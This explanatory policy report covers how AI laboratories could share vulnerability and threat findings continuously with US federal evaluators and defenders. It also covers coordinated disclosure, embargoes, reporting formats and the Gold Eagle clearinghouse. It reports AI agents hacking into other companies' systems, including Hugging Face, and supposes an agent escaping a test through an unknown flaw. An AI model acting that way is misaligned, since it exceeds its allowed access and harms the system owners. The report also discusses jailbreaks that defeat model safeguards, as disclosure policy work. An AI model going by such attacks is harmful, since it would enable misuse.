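# Continuous sharing of vulnerability and threat information between AI laboratories and US federal evaluators

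## What AI laboratories know that government needs, and who receives it

AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large models that can find flaws in program code. In 2026 the models became so good at this that software makers received a flood of flaw reports, and Cybersecurity Dive described the new federal clearinghouse for such reports as a response to that flood. The laboratories, and the companies they give access to their strongest models, therefore often learn of a danger to computer systems before the US government does. Under continuous sharing, they send each finding to the federal agencies that can act on it as soon as they have confirmed it, and the agencies respond to them.

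The United States has only parts of a system for continuously sharing vulnerability and threat information between AI laboratories and federal evaluators. A laboratory can confirm a serious flaw in an afternoon, but at least five federal bodies may then need to know, and no standing channel reaches them all. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gives most of these bodies some part in AI security but has no rule on how a finding that reaches one of them gets to the others. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, adds that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work and how it will be funded.

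### Four kinds of information

A laboratory might have four quite different things to report.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to defeat a program's security. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic provides to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Suppose a bank runs the model over its payment system and finds a flaw in an open-source library that hospitals and water utilities also use. The volunteers who maintain the library need to hear first, because they control the code that everyone else gets updates from. A federal agency that heard before them could do little except keep the flaw secret. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that he did not expect anyone to go to a government clearinghouse first, but saw it as the place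 to go when a flaw needs national coordination.

A model weakness is a flaw in the AI system itself, such as a prompt that gets a model to write attack code its safeguards should make it refuse. A laboratory that finds such a flaw in its own model can start repairing it without notifying anyone. An outside recipient is useful mainly if it can run the model, reproduce the flaw and test for it in other companies' models, which suggests that government testers should receive these reports. They already do similar work, and ExecutiveGov reported that developers often supply them with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. The law separates the possible recipients less clearly. By statute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may receive reports of any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure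 Program* page lists AI among the technologies within its scope. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards arguably fits, although a network defender without access to the model can do little with it.

Evidence of malicious use is a form of threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, by what methods and against which targets. In November 2026 the FBI warned of ARTEX, an AI-driven attack framework. A week later, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Nextgov reported that intruders were believed to have used ARTEX to breach an unclassified system on which US intelligence agencies analyse public information. These reports come from the victims' side, but a laboratory whose model powered such a framework would have the attackers' accounts, the instructions they typed, the hours they worked and perhaps the names of targets they had not yet reached. Software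 makers cannot fix this with a patch. The information is needed chiefly by CISA and the FBI, which can warn the next victim or pursue the attacker, and they need it before the attacker changes accounts. Tatyana Bolton, who directs an industry coalition for the security of industrial control systems, made the same case for sharing in general after attacks on water systems in several states. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quoted her as saying that such information lets the two agencies warn other potential victims before they are harmed.

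Laboratories' own agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also cause incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Although the victim is the obvious first recipient of such news, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI connected it to its agents, so a channel that only carried information from laboratories to government would not have helped much.

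Reporting incidents of this last kind is also awkward because the laboratory is reporting on itself. Section 4 of the executive order makes it a priority for the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI agents to gain unlawful access to data. An accident during a test may well fall outside the criminal law, which generally requires intent, but a company's lawyers will want to consider the legal risk before the company reports it. For the other three kinds, the laboratory is mostly a witness or the owner of a defect that has not yet harmed anyone.

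A single event can also yield several kinds of information. If an agent escapes from a test by exploiting an unknown flaw in a commercial product, the product's maker needs to know about the flaw, the model testers need to know how the agent behaved, and the owner of the system the agent entered needs to know what it accessed or changed. If the whole file goes to one address, some of these recipients will get more than they can use, and others will get what they need too late.

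### Who tests models and who defends networks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had changed its name again, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. ExecutiveGov reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time of its newest agreements in May 2026. It operates on $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated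 Press report carried by ABC News.

CAISI draws much of its expertise from other agencies. It chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories joined through the Energy Department, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The members build tests together and run joint exercises in which they attack a model to find its limits. Where a developer's agreement allows it, a weakness reported to CAISI can therefore reach specialists in fields such as nuclear security without the developer contacting each agency separately.

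The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, is responsible for the classified side of testing. Under section 3 of the executive order, several departments develop a secret benchmark of cyber capability, and the NSA Director determines which models pass the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Although CAISI is the body that laboratories know best, the order does not name it and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

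CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends networks. It issues binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems, helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities, and coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, defends its own systems. CISA and the NSA are involved in testing as well as defense, since both sit on TRAINS and have a role in the benchmark, so they are the agencies most likely to connect testers with defenders.

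The Treasury is involved because the executive order put it in charge of forming Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for AI-discovered software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) presented as a joint effort with CISA and the Department of War. The Treasury does not test models or defend networks for the country at large. Neither does the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House and has a coordinating role. The order requires the departments to consult him on CISA's directives, the clearinghouse and the designation of models. His role may be growing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would answer to him and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, whereas NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a unit that reports directly to the NIST Director. The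 public record does not make clear who will read what a laboratory sends to CAISI.

### Coordinated disclosure and the embargo

Coordinated disclosure was an established procedure for handling software vulnerabilities long before AI models began to find them. The finder tells the software maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and the two publish the flaw only once the repair is ready or an agreed date arrives. Until then, during what is called the embargo, everyone who learns of the flaw agrees not to publish it, because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw to exploit it.

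CISA acts as a go-between when a flaw threatens critical infrastructure. Finders send reports through VINCE, a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with CISA's sponsorship, and they may stay anonymous. CISA divides the work into five steps:

1. Collection: staff gather reports, check them and catalogue them.
2. Analysis: CISA and the maker assess the technical details and the risk.
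3. Coordination of the repair: CISA works with the maker on a patch or update.
4. Application: users get time to install the repair before the public hears of the flaw.
5. Disclosure: CISA publishes an advisory and an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, the CVE list.

If an embargo had no end date, a slow maker could put off fixing a flaw indefinitely. Many finders therefore customarily give the maker 90 days, a limit that Google's Project Zero research team popularized, and then publish whether or not a patch exists. CISA has no single deadline. It weighs the possible damage, the progress of the repair and any sign that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the maker does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to make contact.

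The embargo custom assumes that few others will find the same flaw for about three months. AI models weaken that assumption, because if one laboratory's model found a flaw in an afternoon, a rival's or a criminal's may find it just as quickly. That is a good reason to shorten the embargo, but publishing the flaw when the embargo ends has also become riskier. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes.

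A government agency that learns of a flaw early can prepare defenders, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Lorenc expects every finding to come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". For software vulnerabilities, it is fairly settled that the maker is told first. The embargo suits other kinds of information poorly. Evidence of an attack in progress loses value each day it is withheld, and a company that a stray AI agent has broken into should not have to wait for an agreed publication date to find out.

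### Reporting cycles and continuous channels

Most government reporting rules so far set deadlines. Under a planned federal rule for critical infrastructure, companies would have to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finishing that rule. From January 2027, New York State's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

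These are reporting cycles in that a company may hold what it knows until a fixed date or deadline. A 72-hour deadline is short, but it starts only after an incident, and a flaw that a model has found but nobody has yet exploited is generally not an incident. Disclosure of such a flaw depends on the periodic report, if there is one, or on the company's goodwill.

If a laboratory reports to government every quarter and confirms findings at a steady rate, government learns of each finding between one and about 90 days after the laboratory confirms it, or about 45 days on average. If the laboratory told the software maker at once but told government only in the quarterly report, half of a 90-day embargo would pass, on average, before any federal defender knew of the flaw.

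A continuous channel is a standing arrangement in which the laboratory sends each finding once it is confirmed and the recipient replies. Without a reply, the laboratory cannot know whether the agency had already learned of the flaw from someone else, or whether anyone has warned the operators at risk. Reporting in cycles has the advantage of giving people time to check findings, merge duplicates and discard mistakes. Someone has to do the same work in a continuous channel, and if the agency has too few analysts, findings will wait at the agency instead of at the laboratory.

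### Chronology

- 20 November 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces the TRAINS Taskforce.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the institute as CAISI.
- 30 September 2025: The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act), which protects companies that share cyber threat information, reaches its original expiry date, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) sets out. It lapses briefly that autumn and again early in 2026, before Congress extends it to 30 September 2026.
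- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release, according to NIST.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 14 July 2026: The White House launches Gold Eagle, a date that K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gives.
- 1 September 2026: The House passes a stopgap funding bill that moves the expiry of the 2015 Sharing Act to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.
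- 11 December 2026: The 2015 Sharing Act expires unless Congress extends it again. In early December, The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported, negotiators were still discussing a further stopgap into late March, which could carry the Act with it as the September bill did.

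## What a continuous channel has to do, from report to repair

Between a laboratory's finding and a repaired system, someone has to do nine jobs: take in the report and establish who sent it, make it machine-readable, check it, merge it with duplicates, rank it, route it, control who may pass it on, acknowledge it, and tell the laboratory the outcome. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA describes Gold Eagle as software for intake, validation and the removal of duplicates, with disclosure running through VINCE.

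### Taking in and sorting reports

In 2026 CISA's intake process missed a warning about its own systems. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, which scans public code, found keys to CISA's government cloud accounts in a public repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Attempts to alert CISA included a report to the platform it uses to receive reports of flaws in other organisations' products. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a journalist asked about it, and later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

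A laboratory's channel also needs to authenticate the sender. If anyone could write to it as Anthropic or OpenAI, an attacker could swamp the analysts with invented flaws, or ask about a real one and learn that nobody had repaired it. CISA's incident form, revised in November 2026, lets organisations report without signing in, but those that sign in can track a report and follow it up, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

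On the same form, CISA now uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. When companies use common terms in fixed fields, software can match reports of the same intrusion, and CISA can warn the next target sooner. If five companies each describe the intrusion in their own words, an analyst has to read all five reports to notice that they match. A free-text email to a trusted contact is quick to write, but it leaves the matching to the recipient.

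Validation means confirming that a flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. Without it, the channel passes false alarms to software makers, many of them volunteers, who will learn to ignore it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security and a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if it checked findings before they reached maintainers. Lorenc thought the worry about false alarms a bit outdated, because organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become much better at telling real flaws from invented ones. If he is right, a laboratory can do most of the checking and attach a working demonstration that the agency only has to rerun, but the file will then contain a usable attack.

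Duplicate reports become more likely when several laboratories run similar models over the same popular libraries. If the channel forwards every copy, a maintainer answers the same question five times while another flaw waits. The agency should still count the copies, since an attacker's model can probably find a flaw that two models found independently. Software cannot rely on identical wording to spot duplicates. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI models. Security researchers warned them that slightly different versions of one report could flood the system, and suggested matching reports by meaning.

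An analyst then has to decide which report to open first, based on the possible damage, the number of systems that run the software, and whether attackers already know of the flaw. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed, only two collected this information, one run by Google and the other by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the team at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates disclosure. Without a ranking, analysts open reports in the order they arrive, and a flaw in hospital software may wait behind a hundred trivial ones. In May 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the government would not keep up with newly discovered flaws through traditional mechanisms, according to Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s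 latest cyber efforts* (2026).

### Passing reports on and answering them

Routing matters most when a flaw is in a component that many products share. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a problem in one AI model does not check whether other vendors' products have the same weakness. The report often goes to only one vendor, leaving the others exposed. A continuous channel therefore needs a list, prepared in advance, of who receives each kind of finding. For software flaws, it also needs a record of which products contain which components.

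Each person on that list has to know what they may pass on and when the embargo ends. Without these terms, recipients have to guess, and a well-meaning agency that publishes an advisory too early could alert attackers while the maker is still writing the patch. Someone must also have the authority to end the embargo early, for example when a second laboratory sees attackers using the flaw and secrecy no longer protects anyone.

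CISA and four allied cyber authorities advise software suppliers to acknowledge a report within two or three business days, according to Help Net Security. An automatic receipt can be immediate, but for an acknowledgement to be useful, the agency should also give the report a number and say whether it already knew of the flaw. CISA's incident form gives reporters a number, which they use to link any malicious code they submit through a separate form. A laboratory that hears nothing must either wait or write to someone else, and a second report adds to the duplicates.

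Finally, the channel has to tell the laboratory whether the maker accepted the flaw, whether a patch exists and, if the agency rejected the report, why. Once there is a patch, the laboratory can run its model against the patched code to see whether the repair holds, which few others can do as quickly. Without an answer, the laboratory does not know when it may publish, and its staff have little reason to work hard on the next report. Longpre and colleagues include status updates to the finder in their technical design, so the idea is practical, but it depends on recipients recording what they did.

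### Formats that already exist

Defenders already have standards for several of these jobs.

| Standard | What it carries | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| STIX | A structured description of a threat, such as an attacker's server address, a malicious file or a method | Load it into security tools and compare it with other reports |
| TAXII | STIX data in transit between computers | Receive new threat data automatically |
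| CVE identifier | A unique number for one flaw | Be sure that a patch, a scanner and a news report concern the same flaw |
| CSAF advisory | A machine-readable notice of affected products, versions and remedies | Check its own inventory by software |
| Traffic Light Protocol | A colour label for onward sharing | See who else may receive the information |

Suppose a laboratory discovers that someone is using its model to write attack code and is controlling the attack from a particular server. An analyst can describe the server and the activity in STIX and send the record over TAXII. A water utility's security tools could then block the server's address without anyone retyping it. For a flaw in a software library, the CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw, and the maker's CSAF advisory lists the affected versions. CISA and its allies recommend that makers publish such advisories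 without a paywall and assign CVE numbers even to flaws they find themselves.

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a sender marks information with one of four colours to show who may see it: red for named recipients only; amber for the recipient's organisation and, where necessary, its clients; green for the wider community; and clear for everyone. The colour sets no end date, so it covers only part of an embargo, and it works only if recipients honour it.

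### Why model weaknesses fit these formats poorly

A jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, has no obvious place in these standards. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA and CERT/CC, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found no machine-readable standard that coordinating bodies use to share such reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

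This confirmed the argument of Longpre and others, in a 2025 paper on outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems, that reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable. They defined "flaw" broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This definition includes problems that a software security team would turn away, but a recipient then has to sort very different things. Developers also differ in what they count as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found seven vendors that exclude attacks resulting from expected model behaviour. A laboratory could in good faith leave out of its reports something that a federal evaluator would call a weakness.

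Researchers also often give the same prompting technique different names, according to *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models. CVE numbers could help, and McIlvenny says that her institute can issue them for AI flaws. But Longpre and colleagues counted only two entries in the CVE catalogue that related to machine learning. A CVE entry also normally points to particular versions of a product, but developers offer a model through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, and may change it without users noticing. Most of the forms in the survey collected only the model's name, although developers need to know the version and how the user accessed it to find the fault.

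How to rate the severity of a flaw is just as unsettled. Software security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. *LLM in the Middle* gives the example of an insider threat that receives the same score whether a company runs the model on its own machines or on someone else's, although the exposure differs. Academic researchers also told Longpre and colleagues that a model that habitually flatters users may do little harm to any one person but a good deal across millions.

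Officials have already had to make such a judgement under pressure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic modelled the draft on CVSS and is writing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A shared scale would let an agency compare reports from different laboratories, but the companies writing this one stand to lose from high scores.

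A model weakness is harder to reproduce than a software flaw. An analyst with a copy of a vulnerable program can usually trigger the flaw at will. A language model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so the report needs a success rate as well as a prompt. Outsiders can reach most commercial models only through the developer's servers, and they can't rerun the test once the developer changes the model. A federal evaluator therefore needs continuing access to the version in the report. A laboratory can reproduce a weakness more easily than an outside researcher because it knows the version and has the logs.

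A jailbreak report may itself be dangerous, because anyone with an account can paste in the prompt until the developer blocks it, often without technical skill. The prompt may work on a rival's model as well. A software patch stops an exploit on every machine that has installed it, but blocking one jailbreak prompt may leave others that still work. One contributor to AI Frontiers combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in two of four leading models. If a flaw can't be completely repaired, it makes little sense to set an embargo that ends with the repair.

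Even holding the evidence can be illegal, so a person who attaches sexual images of children produced by a model to a report may commit an offence. FLARE-AI, the reporting software from Longpre and colleagues, opens with a question about such material and directs these cases to specialised authorities. Other users answer six required questions, and more if they choose, and the software produces a machine-readable report. The user decides who receives it, and the software can also convert it into formats suited to the CVE catalogue, CERT/CC or CISA.

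Carnegie Mellon University has since connected FLARE-AI to VINCE, where specialists review reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies. FLARE-AI is the most developed proposal so far, and the people who would receive the reports helped design it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or quicker repairs, and leave that to future work. They built it chiefly for outside finders. A laboratory could use the format to report weaknesses in its own models, but the form cannot give CAISI access to those models.

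### What a 90-day wait costs

The average wait under quarterly reporting is 45 days if findings arrive evenly over the 90-day cycle. But they may come in bursts, for instance when a laboratory first runs a new model over a large body of code. If a burst falls in the first week of a cycle, most of the findings wait about twelve weeks.

Attackers are often faster than that. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident response firm Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at −7 days, meaning that attackers used the flaw an average of seven days before the software maker released a patch. Google's analysts put the figure at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

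The average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and many flaws are never exploited. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reported that Mandiant looked at 138 exploited flaws for 2023 and got a mean of five days. Of these, 70% were zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. A mean can also mislead, because a few flaws that spies used for months pull it down a long way. If attackers exploit eight flaws ten days after the patch and two flaws 75 days before it, the mean for all ten is −7 days. So the figure shows that waiting for the patch before warning anyone is often too late, but not that attackers typically strike a week before the patch.

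The 45 days and the seven days have different starting points, so comparing them also requires knowing how long the maker takes to write the patch. Suppose the laboratory tells the maker at once but tells the government only at the end of the quarter, and that attackers begin seven days before the patch. If the patch takes 30 days, exploitation starts 23 days after the laboratory confirms the finding. The government hears of the finding before then only if the laboratory confirmed it in the last 23 days of the 90-day cycle, which is true of about 26% of findings. With a 90-day patch the share is 92%, and with a 14-day patch it is 8%. Quarterly reporting becomes less useful as makers get faster at repair. A continuous channel that took three days to process a report would inform the government before exploitation started in all three cases.

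This calculation assumes that every flaw matches Mandiant's average, and it applies only to flaws that attackers also find. A 45-day delay may do no harm if only the laboratory knows about a flaw, but the laboratory cannot tell in advance which flaws attackers will also find.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The government has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a real-time channel for threat information, since 2016. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created it because the 2015 Sharing Act required the department to set up a way for federal agencies to receive such information from companies. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), examines AIS.

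A participant's computer sends CISA an indicator, such as the address of a malicious server, in STIX format. Software checks the record for personal information and refers anything doubtful to a person. CISA removes the sender's name and passes the record on, machine to machine, under a Traffic Light Protocol label. Each record goes into one or more of three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies that have signed a further agreement. Joining is free, and participants don't have to contribute indicators.

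DHS OIG published these totals, of which the indicator counts also include defensive measures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse between 2020 and 2022 was mainly due to one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators and stopped because of security concerns, according to SC Media. The loss of participants had a different cause. The Inspector General found that CISA had no outreach strategy to recruit and keep organisations that would supply data, as The Record reported in 2024. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress in improving the quality of the information while membership was still growing.

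The recovery in 2024 is weaker than the total implies, because a single cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, which suggests that the total counts many records twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The auditors approached 135 participants about AIS, and the ten who replied called it useful, but none of them was a federal agency.

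CISA officials gave the auditors several reasons for the poor uptake. Many commercial security tools do not support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so participants cannot easily use the indicators. Agencies are reluctant to share data about their own incidents. Recipients complained less about the volume than about the difficulty of finding what mattered to their sector. To address separate concerns about quality, CISA had added its own score to each indicator so that participants could filter out likely false alarms. When CISA announced an overhaul for 2024, it wrote that it had prioritized speed in the early days, but that practitioners now also wanted context and precision.

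Only some of these failings would carry over to a laboratory channel. AIS moves huge numbers of small facts, while a laboratory would send far fewer findings with much more detail in each. Dependence on one large contributor is a greater danger, because only a handful of laboratories have the strongest models, and losing one could remove a large share of what the government receives. Classification could also be an obstacle if the NSA takes part. CISA passed 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures to a few infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, after deciding that the results did not justify the cost in technology and staff.

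AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. In September 2025 CISA had no approved plan for it beyond the expiry of the 2015 Sharing Act, but told the auditors that it did not intend to close the system soon. It promised to weigh the system's costs and benefits by 30 June 2026 and to present the findings to its leadership if Congress did not renew the Act. Congress has since passed short extensions of the Act, and CISA does not appear to have published a decision.

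CISA is planning a successor, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES), which would absorb AIS and add commercial threat feeds. The agency asked companies to propose a first working version by 4 March, according to Defense Daily's *CISA Solicits For Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Platform*. A procurement forecast listed in HigherGov's *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform* put the contract at $50 million to $100 million, with an award expected in April 2026.

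## The case for a single federal clearinghouse

AIS mostly carries information about attackers. Unpatched flaws need more careful handling, and the administration has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate work on them. The White House says the clearinghouse will reduce duplicate scanning and get ranked, usable information to defenders in government and private companies.

One reason for a national clearinghouse is that banks, hospitals and power stations often run the same open-source code. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that many commercial products contain. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that CISA, companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software. Many companies did not know they had Log4j, because few document the open-source code in their products. A banking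 association can warn banks about such a flaw, but it has no list of the hospitals that use the same tool.

The government also knows more than most software makers about what attackers want. Cybersecurity Dive cites the government's knowledge of foreign states' plans for espionage and sabotage, and of the industries that criminal gangs have recently started to attack. Suppose two flaws look equally severe, but one is in software that seaports use, and a foreign intelligence service has been probing seaports for weeks. An agency that knows this can tell the maker to fix the seaport software first. Large security firms such as Mandiant also see intrusions in many industries, but they lack the government's intelligence on foreign states and work mainly for paying customers.

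The argument is most convincing for small operators. The partners in Athena, a coordination program that Chainguard launched in 2026, include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, but a small town's water utility is unlikely to belong to anything similar. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, thought that sharing would help local governments and other small operators that cannot find and respond to new flaws on their own. Some run custom-built industrial systems that they cannot patch, so they need advice on other ways to reduce the risk.

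### What the executive order requires

Most of section 2 of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own systems. It gave officials 30 days to prioritize the defense of national security, military and civilian federal systems. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts these duties first. Section 2(c) also directs CISA to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get.

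Section 2(d) of the order, a single sentence, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced Gold Eagle 42 days after the President signed the order. Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, presented it to the press. Trump later dismissed him for lacking cybersecurity credentials, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*, and Kirsten Davies, formerly head of cybersecurity at Unilever, took over.

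Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities". Deconflicting scans means stopping several organisations from searching the same code while other code goes unsearched. If five companies each plan to run a model over the same 200 libraries, they will carry out 1,000 scans. If they divided the list, they would need only 200 and could use the other 800 on code that nobody has examined. Gunter Ollmann, the chief technology officer of the security firm Cobalt, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that duplicate scanning also takes up hours that could go into repairs.

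These savings are possible only among organisations that tell the clearinghouse what they plan to scan. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Attackers will not coordinate their scans either. She thought coordinating government agencies' own scans was more realistic. In *Gold Eagle*, Luta Security's post on the launch, she added that participants might waste less computing power scanning the same targets. Some duplication among participants is still worth keeping, since one model may find a flaw that another missed.

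The clearinghouse also "discovers and validates" flaws, so it has to search for them as well as receive reports. A senior White House official said it would use closed commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A month earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline over security concerns, before changing course. Gold Eagle's search for flaws therefore depends on models that private companies control and the government may restrict.

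Moussouris sees more need for central validation than Lorenc does. Both could be right, since a small company running a model for the first time may need a lot of help with validation that a laboratory with its own security team can mostly do itself.

Section 2(d) has the clearinghouse coordinate and prioritize repairs. Moussouris doubts that one ranking can suit everyone. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 gives federal agencies four criteria for prioritizing security updates. By her count, at least two and possibly three are subjective and depend on the organisation. A flaw in a payment program may be urgent for a bank but trivial for a hospital that has the program on one disconnected machine. This is a good objection to a compulsory national ranking of repairs, but Gold Eagle can be useful without one. It could tell everyone which flaws attackers are using or are likely to use,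 and let operators combine that with what they know about their own machines.

The last task is to coordinate the "distribution of vulnerability patches". Makers usually write and deliver their own patches, so the clearinghouse would mainly tell people that a patch exists and why they should install it soon. The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed supported this function more than any other. Lorenc called it "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Gold Eagle could also spread patches that would otherwise stay within one company. When a maker stops supporting an old version of a program, some users write their own patch, and others still running that version may never hear of it.

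The clearinghouse is to work "in voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. A laboratory does not have to send anything, and the clearinghouse cannot order a maker to fix a flaw or an operator to install a patch. Voluntary reporting weakens the argument that government can see across sectors, because its view will have gaps wherever companies choose not to report. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may hesitate to disclose an unrepaired flaw without clearer legal protection. The administration shares some of this concern, and the senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the 2015 Sharing Act lapsed.

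The order does not provide new money either. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text in the Federal Register, and the White House said Gold Eagle relies on existing government authorities and resources. Section 2(e) directs the Office of Management and Budget to look for money in existing grant programs, but only for applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws. Section 2(f) widens the government's hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists. Neither provision pays maintainers to repair the flaws these tools find.

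### From a report to a case in VINCE

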